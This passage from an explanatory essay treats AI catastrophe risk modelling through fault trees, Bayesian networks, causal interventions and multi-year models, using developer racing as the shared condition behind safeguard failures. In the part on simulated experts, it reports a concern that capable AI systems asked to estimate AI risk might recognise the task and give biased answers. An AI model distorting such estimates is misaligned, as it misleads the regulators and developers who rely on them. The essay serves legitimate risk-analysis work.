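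(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.105

Averaging the experts' estimates before multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The choice of expert has the same mathematical effect as a common cause. It may also reflect one, if the first expert assumed racing and the second assumed there was none. An analyst who suspects this should ask each expert for two sets of estimates, one with racing and one without.

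Jackson and colleagues suggest a way of combining such estimates with data. The analyst treats an expert's probability as if it came from a certain number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert says that evaluations miss half of all flaws under racing, and the analyst counts this as ten cases with five misses. If ten real tests under racing then produce eight misses, the new estimate is

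(5 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 0.65

If the analyst had counted the expert's opinion as 40 cases, the new estimate would have been (20 + 8) / 50 = 0.56. This simple method requires a record of whether developers were racing at the time of each test. Without one, the analyst has to estimate that too, which makes the result less certain.

### Simulated experts

SaferAI's team used simulated experts for the other eight models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'. As a result, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage from AI, in some cases more than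 ten times as large.

The simulated experts were also less consistent in one respect. The team told them that an AI able to solve a harder task could solve all the easier ones too, yet they sometimes predicted that the more capable AI would help attackers less. Similar inconsistencies could affect estimates for background conditions. An analyst would need to check, for example, that a simulated expert does not rate a safeguard as more reliable under intense racing than under moderate racing without giving a reason.

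In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Some participants were sceptical of simulated experts, but interest in testing them was strong because suitable human specialists are rare. The paper also raises the problem of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the model is meant to assess. More capable systems might recognise such a task and give biased answers. Professional forecasters are another possible source of estimates, though they might be better suited to estimating the probability of a law or a race than the chance that AI helps with a technical step in an attack.

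### Whether added detail is worth it

The workshop did not settle which kind of model to use. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other methods suit particular kinds of AI risk. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and the paper describes this assumption as rarely justified. Modelling the dependence is costly, however, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. With n parameters, there are

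n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, which is 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. Participants doubted that the available data justifies more complex models. If the evidence is poor, added detail can give a false impression of accuracy, and the results may depend heavily on guesses. Describing how parameters depend on one another could even introduce so much new uncertainty that it defeats the purpose.

This is a good argument against estimating 45 separate correlations, but it applies less to modelling one shared condition. Suppose ten safeguards all depend on racing and are otherwise independent. The analyst needs one probability for racing and two for each safeguard (its chance of failure with and without racing), or 21 in total. Estimating ten average failure rates and 45 correlations instead would take 55 numbers. A parent node is therefore one of the least demanding ways to include dependence,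 provided that most of the dependence comes from that condition.

Leaving racing out also distorts the result. In the running example, it reduces the calculated probability of harm from 0.0086 to 0.00572. If the analyst knows the average failure rates and includes racing, but underestimates its effect on each safeguard by half, the result is 0.00644, which is still too low but closer to the true value. If the analyst instead overestimates both effects by half, the result is 0.0122, which is further from the true value than the figure without racing. In this example, including a rough guess of racing's effect is more accurate than leaving racing out, as long as the guess is less than about 1.4 times the true effect.

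The participants' doubts matter more when a model includes many conditions. An analyst who included ten, each affecting most steps, would have to invent a large share of the numbers. It seems reasonable to include only the one or two conditions that probably link the most steps, at least until there is better evidence.

To deal with the uncertainty, workshop participants mainly proposed building several models and comparing them. They largely agreed that no single model would be enough, partly because different decisions call for different models. A regulator checking whether a risk exceeds a limit needs a model that is clear around that limit, while someone choosing between safety measures needs one that represents how each measure works. The paper compares this approach to climate science, where researchers combine the results of many models and give more weight to those that have predicted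 well. For catastrophic AI risks, there are no past outcomes to use in calculating such weights.

Models can still be useful if they disagree about the size of a risk but agree about what to do. Take the plain fault tree and the network for the running example, and suppose a developer can afford one of two improvements:

| Improvement | Harm in the plain tree | Harm in the network |
|---|---|---|
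| None | 0.00572 | 0.0086 |
| Halve the evaluation's failure rate | 0.00286 | 0.0043 |
| Keep oversight's failure rate at 0.1 even under racing | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

Improving oversight leaves less risk than improving the evaluation in both models, so the developer can rank the two options without deciding which model is right. But the size of the advantage differs greatly. In the plain tree, it is so small that a difference in cost could easily reverse the choice. In the network, improving oversight leaves about 40 per cent less risk than improving the evaluation.

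Comparing models also cannot make up for a condition that all of them omit. The plain tree cannot represent an agreement to slow the race, so a regulator cannot use it to rank that option against the other two. If five models all omitted racing, similar results from them would not be evidence that racing is unimportant. At least one model in the comparison needs to include racing, even if its probabilities are rough.

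For conditions that are impractical to model, participants proposed recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and how confident the analysts are. For SaferAI's models, this record could include the assumptions that there is full access to AI and that defenders do not adapt.

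## Acting on a condition, and conditions that change

A regulator considering an agreement to end the race between developers needs to know how likely harm would be if the agreement worked. The probability of harm without racing, as used so far, describes a world in which developers happen not to be racing. The two probabilities are equal in the running example, but they can differ when racing has causes of its own. The example also covers only a single release, whereas a race may last for years or end because of the harm it causes.

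### Observing calm and creating it

Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use a garden sprinkler to explain the difference between observing that a variable has a certain value and intervening to set it to that value. They write an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither.

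Pearl's rule for an intervention is to cut every arrow into the variable, fix its value, and leave all the other probability tables unchanged. The analyst deletes that variable's factor from the product of probabilities that defines the network. Turning on the sprinkler cuts the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, so the season keeps its original probabilities. Only variables further along the arrows from the sprinkler, such as the wetness of the pavement, can change.

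The rule works only if the arrows run from causes to effects, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not require. An analyst could draw an arrow from the evaluation to racing, state how likely racing is after a missed flaw, and get the same joint probabilities. But cutting that arrow would imply that ending the race has no effect on the evaluation.

In the running example, racing (R) has no arrows into it, so intervening on it removes none. The probability of harm without racing is therefore 0.001 whether someone observes that there is no racing or prevents it.

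### When weak regulation encourages racing

Now suppose that weak regulation (W) has a probability of 0.5. Racing has a probability of 0.6 under weak regulation and 0.2 under strong regulation, which still makes 0.4 overall. The evaluation (E) depends on racing as before. Oversight (O) now depends only on regulation, and fails with probability 0.34 if regulation is weak and 0.1 if it is strong:

> O ← W → R → E

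The flawed model (M) still has a probability of 0.1, and harm still requires M, E and O together. The overall probability of harm is 0.00668.

Without racing, the evaluation misses a flaw with probability 0.1, so the probability of harm depends on regulation. An observer and someone who prevents racing agree about the harm in each row below, but they have to weight the rows differently:

| Regulation | Harm without racing | Weight after observing no racing | Weight after preventing racing |
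|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Weak | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.0034 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0018 | 0.0022 |

Racing is less common under strong regulation, so observing no racing is evidence that regulation is strong. Preventing racing does not strengthen regulation, so the weights on strong and weak regulation stay at one half each, and the remaining risk is 22 per cent higher than the figure based on observing no racing.

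The gap is wider if the analyst compares racing with no racing. The probability of harm is 0.014 when racing is observed and 0.011 when someone brings racing about. The difference between the results of the two interventions, usually called the *average causal effect*, is 0.011 − 0.0022 = 0.0088. The difference between the observed probabilities with and without racing is 0.0122, which overstates the effect of racing by 39 per cent. Software can do the cutting. For example, *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024) uses a program called GeNIe to simulate interventions on risk factors for diabetes.

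In an extreme case, observing a condition is no guide to the effect of acting on it. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof about two variables that always copy a common cause and have no effect on each other. If the cause has a probability of 0.1, observing one variable makes the other certain, but setting it leaves the other's probability at 0.1.

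An analyst can sometimes get the right answer without any information on the common cause. Galles and Pearl give several conditions that allow this, and one applies here because racing affects harm only through the evaluation. Suppose there were long records of racing, harm, and whether each evaluation would miss a flaw, but none of regulation. When the evaluation would miss a flaw, harm would follow in 2.8 per cent of cases under racing and 1.8 per cent without it. Racing has no further effect once the evaluation has failed, so this difference comes entirely from regulation. The analyst averages it out using the overall frequency of racing, then multiplies by the evaluation's failure rate without racing:

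0.1 × (0.4 × 0.028 + 0.6 × 0.018) = 0.0022

Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, though they might become available for minor incidents. The method also fails if racing weakens oversight directly, as it does in the original example.

### The figure each device gives

A house event normally gives the intervention figure. Suppose the fault tree includes weak regulation as a basic event with a probability of 0.5, and racing as a switch that affects only the evaluation. Turning racing off does not change regulation, so oversight fails with its average probability of 0.22 and the tree gives 0.0022. The analyst must assume that the switch affects nothing except through racing. The probabilities must also suit the question, because if experts estimated oversight's failure rate from calm periods, they would say 0.18 and the same tree would give 0.0018.

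This affects the hand calculation that combines two runs of a house event. Weighting the intervention figures by the probability of racing gives 0.4 × 0.011 + 0.6 × 0.0022 = 0.00572, but the overall probability of harm is 0.00668. The law of total probability applies to the observed figures, 0.014 and 0.0018, so an analyst who wants both the overall risk and the effect of a policy may need two sets of runs.

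An inhibit gate above the whole tree gives zero in either case, because it lets no harm through without racing. If the gate is lower down and adds only the extra evaluation failures that racing causes, setting the probability of racing to zero gives 0.0022. As with the house event, the analyst has to enter oversight's average failure rate, not its rate in calm periods.

A conditioning branch normally gives 0.0018, because the correct entry for oversight on the calm branch is its failure rate given calm, 0.18. To get 0.0022, the analyst splits the tree on regulation first, then sets the probability of racing to zero on both regulation branches. Deleting the racing paths and rescaling the rest would give 0.0018 again, because that is how an analyst updates a tree on an observation.

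A Bayesian network can give either figure. Entering "no racing" as evidence gives 0.0018, and cutting the arrow first gives 0.0022. This distinction is easy to miss in "what-if" analysis, which Jackson and colleagues, in their work on cyber thresholds, describe as entering theoretical states for the nodes. Entering a state treats it as an observation, so the analysis could misstate the benefit of a defence that organisations adopt for reasons that also affect their risk.

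### Policies that do more than one thing

Cutting the arrows assumes that the action directly changes only the chosen variable, and that any other changes follow from that one. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, call this an atomic intervention and give an example of an action that may not be one. To find out whether wealth makes a person happy, someone gives the person a large sum of money and tells them it is stolen. If the person cares where the money came from, the gift affects their happiness both through their wealth and through their knowledge that the money is stolen.

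Most ways of ending a race between AI developers would have side effects too. An agreement enforced by inspectors might also improve oversight. If it reduced oversight's average failure rate from 0.22 to 0.15, the probability of harm would be 0.0015. Merging the competing companies would also end the race, but might leave fewer outsiders able to notice problems. If that raised the failure rate to 0.30, the probability of harm would be 0.003. To estimate the effect of a policy of "preventing racing", the analyst therefore has to specify how the race would be prevented.

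An influence diagram can make the policy explicit. It extends a Bayesian network with decision nodes, whose values somebody chooses (like the safety measures in ASI-PATH), and sometimes with a node for how much the decision maker values each outcome. Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) calls the uncertain variables chance nodes, so a Bayesian network is an influence diagram with only chance nodes. Influence diagrams usually show decision nodes as squares and chance nodes as ovals. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the decision maker will know that variable's value when choosing.

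A decision node needs no probability. If regulation is a decision, the analyst can drop the 0.5 and calculate the risk under each option. An agreement to slow the race could be another decision node, with an arrow into racing. Racing would remain a chance node, because companies might break the agreement. Suppose the agreement halves the chance of racing under either kind of regulation:

| Policy | Probability of harm |
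|---|---|
| No change | 0.0067 |
| Agreement that halves the chance of racing | 0.0044 |
| Complete prevention of racing | 0.0022 |
| Strong regulation | 0.0018 |
| Strong regulation and complete prevention of racing | 0.001 |

Strong regulation does slightly better than ending the race entirely, even though it leaves a 20 per cent chance of racing, because it also improves oversight. An analyst who could only turn racing on or off in the model could not have found this. Strong regulation and observing calm both give 0.0018, but only by coincidence.

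Whether a condition should be drawn as a decision (a square) or an uncertainty (an oval) depends on who is using the model. A legislature can choose the strength of regulation, but a developer has to treat it as uncertain. The developer also can't choose whether its rivals race, though it can choose its own pace.

However, the arrows in an influence diagram do not always represent causes, as *Agent Incentives* (2021) notes. Heckerman and Shachter show this with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the person bets on heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet changing the bet would change whether the person wins on any particular toss. Heckerman and Shachter therefore require everything a decision affects to be reachable from it by following the arrows, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence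 Diagrams* (2019) summarises.

Galles and Pearl point out that an analyst using an ordinary influence diagram must anticipate each action and give it a decision node, whereas in a causal network the analyst can model an action on any variable later by removing the arrows into it. For a policy model, it seems sensible to use decision nodes for the options under discussion and keep the arrows causal so that other options can be analyzed if someone proposes them.

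### Was racing a cause of the accident?

Investigators want to know what caused a particular accident. *Actual causality in fault trees*, published in July 2026 by three researchers at the University of Twente and elsewhere, applies Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of such "actual causes" to fault trees.

Besides the equations for the gates, the model has an outside variable for each basic event that sets the event's value. The outside variables make up the context, meaning the factors that influence the system but that the model does not explain. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. It can act on a gate in the middle of the tree as well as on a basic event, so the model can represent a subsystem failing for a reason the analyst missed.

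An actual cause has to meet three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, changing the cause must be able to prevent the effect, possibly with some other variables held fixed. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The second condition is the difficult one, and the theory has three versions of it. The original version lets the investigator set the other variables to values they did not actually have, within limits. The updated version adds that the effect must still occur if the investigator makes only some of those changes. The modified version lets the investigator hold the other variables only at their actual values.

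The researchers illustrate the differences with a canal lock in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when they see fish waiting:

> Lock stays shut ← OR ← power fails, alert fails

> Alert fails ← AND ← public does not ring, operator does not notice

Suppose the power fails and the public does not ring, but the operator notices the fish. The power failure is a cause under every version. The public's failure is not, because the alert as a whole did not fail. But an analyst could draw the same logic differently:

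> Lock stays shut ← AND ← (power fails OR public does not ring), (power fails OR operator does not notice)

This tree has the same minimal cut sets, but under the original version the public's failure now counts as a cause, because every gate between it and the top event has failed. Under the updated version it is not a cause in either tree, though results can still differ for some other pairs of equivalent trees. Results under the modified version depend only on a tree's logic, not on how the tree is drawn.

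The main results are simple rules for finding causes in trees made of AND and OR gates:

- In the original version, a cause is a single event that happened, with a path of events that also happened leading from it to the top. There is an exception for paths on which an AND gate and an OR gate share an input, but only 10 of 54 real-world trees in a benchmark had any such paths.
- The updated version also requires the top event to survive when the investigator switches off the other inputs to the OR gates on that path.
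- In the modified version, a cause is a smallest group of basic events that happened and without which the top event would not have. If all three failures happened at the lock, the power failure and the public's failure would be one joint cause, and the power failure and the operator's failure another.

Under the original and updated versions, if all the events in a minimal cut set happened, each of them is a cause. Checking a proposed cause is quick under the modified version, but under the other two it can take impractically long in large trees.

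Whether racing can count as a cause therefore depends on how the analyst represented it. If racing is only part of the context, as in a tree that contains only M, E and O, or is a house event that the program has pruned, it cannot count as a cause under the theory, however much it contributed. If racing is the condition on an inhibit gate at the top of the tree, it is a cause of every accident, because it belongs to the only cut set.

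The fault tree in which racing adds extra failures to each safeguard gives a more useful answer. In the original running example, the probability of harm under racing is 0.02, and the probability that the safeguards would have failed even without racing is 0.001. So 95 per cent of the harm that occurs under racing would not have happened without it, and the other 5 per cent would have happened anyway.

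But these probabilities alone don't determine the 95 per cent figure. The tree with separate versions of each safeguard gives the same 0.02 and 0.001, yet treats failure under racing and failure without it as independent events. If harm occurs under racing in that tree, the chance that both safeguards would also have failed without racing is only 0.1 × 0.1, so in 99 per cent of cases the harm would not have occurred without racing. (The paper's rules don't cover this tree, because it contains NOT gates, but one can check directly what happens when racing is removed.) The 95 per cent seems more plausible, because a rushed evaluation would probably miss any flaw that a careful one would miss. An investigator who calls racing a cause should say whether they assumed that failures with and without racing are independent.

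The Twente researchers leave probabilities to future work, so their method identifies causes only when the investigator knows which events happened. This requirement is hard to meet for AI incidents, where it may be unclear whether the evaluators lacked time or the flaw was hard to find.

### A race that lasts ten years

Return to the original running example, without regulation, and suppose that a developer releases one model a year for ten years. The yearly probability of harm is 0.02 under racing and 0.001 without it. If racing is settled at the start and never changes, the probability of at least one harm in the decade is

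0.4 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) = 0.079

If racing is instead drawn afresh each year, with the same probability of 0.4, every year carries the average risk of 0.0086:

1 − (1 − 0.0086)¹⁰ = 0.083

A permanent race makes at least one harm slightly less likely than yearly draws do. The expected number of harms is 0.086 in both cases, but fixed racing concentrates them in the same worlds. Four worlds in ten have a race every year, and some of these suffer harm more than once, while the other six are almost safe throughout. The probability of two or more harms is 0.65 per cent with fixed racing and 0.32 per cent with yearly draws. If the first harm would be an existential catastrophe, only the probability of at least one harm matters, and the two assumptions give nearly the same result. For disasters that society can survive, repeated harm is twice as likely if the race persists.

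Persistence also changes what people should learn from an accident. If a harm occurs in the first year, the probability that there was a race that year is 0.93. If the race is permanent, the risk for the following year rises from 0.0086 to 0.0187. If racing is instead drawn anew each year, the risk stays at 0.0086 because the draws are independent.

An analyst who multiplies yearly results from a static model assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the background condition is drawn anew each year. An event tree can represent a permanent race by splitting on racing once, before the first release. If racing can start or stop each year, the tree needs a new split every year, which gives 1,024 possible histories of racing alone over ten years.

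A Bayesian network can represent the same thing more compactly by using a copy of the network for each year, with an arrow from racing in one year to racing in the next. Suppose a race has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next year, and a calm year has a 1 in 15 chance of being followed by a race. The probability of racing then stays at 0.4 each year, and the probability of at least one harm in the decade is 8.1 per cent, between the two extremes.

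### Incidents that change the conditions

Conditions can also respond to harm. A serious incident might lead a government to tighten regulation, which would reduce both racing and the chance of another incident. Showing this in a single network would require an arrow from harm back to regulation. Since arrows already run from regulation to harm through racing and oversight, this would create a loop, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Jackson and colleagues list this in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* as one of the limits of standard networks for systems whose parts interact over time.

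With yearly copies, the arrow runs forward in time and there is no loop:

> Regulation in year 1 → harm in year 1 → regulation in year 2 → harm in year 2

In the variant where regulation affects both racing and oversight, harm in the first year raises the probability that regulation is weak to 0.87. If regulation never changes and racing is drawn again each year given the regulation, the probability of harm in the second year rises from 0.0067 to 0.0102. If the incident always leads to strong regulation, the probability instead falls to 0.0018, and a model without this feedback would get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

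This kind of feedback reduces total risk over a decade only slightly, because harm is rare and regulation tightens only after it occurs. Responding to near misses, where oversight prevents the harm in time, would help sooner. In this variant, near misses are about three times as common as harm.

The yearly response can also be a decision. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that an arrow from a variable into a decision node means the decision maker can observe that variable before acting, so what happens in one period can inform the action in the next. The analyst could compare a rule that tightens regulation after any near miss with one that tightens it only after harm occurs. A government might instead respond to an incident abroad by urging its own companies to move faster, and the analyst would then have to raise the probability of racing in the second year's tables.

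Yearly copies need more probabilities. The variant needs eight for a single year: one for regulation, two for racing, one for the flawed model, and two for each safeguard. If regulation also depends on last year's regulation and whether there was harm, and racing also depends on last year's racing, each needs four more. A ten-year model then needs 16 probabilities if the same tables apply every year, or 125 if the analyst lets every table change from year to year. Reusing the tables leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate, but it assumes that evaluations will be as good in the tenth year as in the first, which is hard to believe given how quickly AI changes.

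Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on discussed this trade-off. Most current AI risk models are snapshots, which typically show a likely attack against an assumed set of defences. But attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack, which may last for weeks, and both change their methods from month to month. Jackson and colleagues conclude that one representative attack may not cover the risks of a single year, let alone several. They consider it technically feasible to add time-indexed nodes, rules for how defenders respond, or explicit feedback, but warn that this substantially increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

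They give two alternatives. Analysts can keep the model static and update or replace it often, or they can use agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many individual actors and their interactions. Workshop participants worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation both lack the resources to keep up with new risks.

Frequently updating a snapshot model is probably enough for a decision about the next release. If racing has its own node, the analyst can often revise its probability and keep the estimates for the safeguards. But no matter how often the analyst updates it, a snapshot cannot show what a rule for responding to incidents would achieve over ten years, because it leaves out the response. For that question, a rough model with two or three yearly copies and one feedback arrow would be more useful than a detailed model of a single year.
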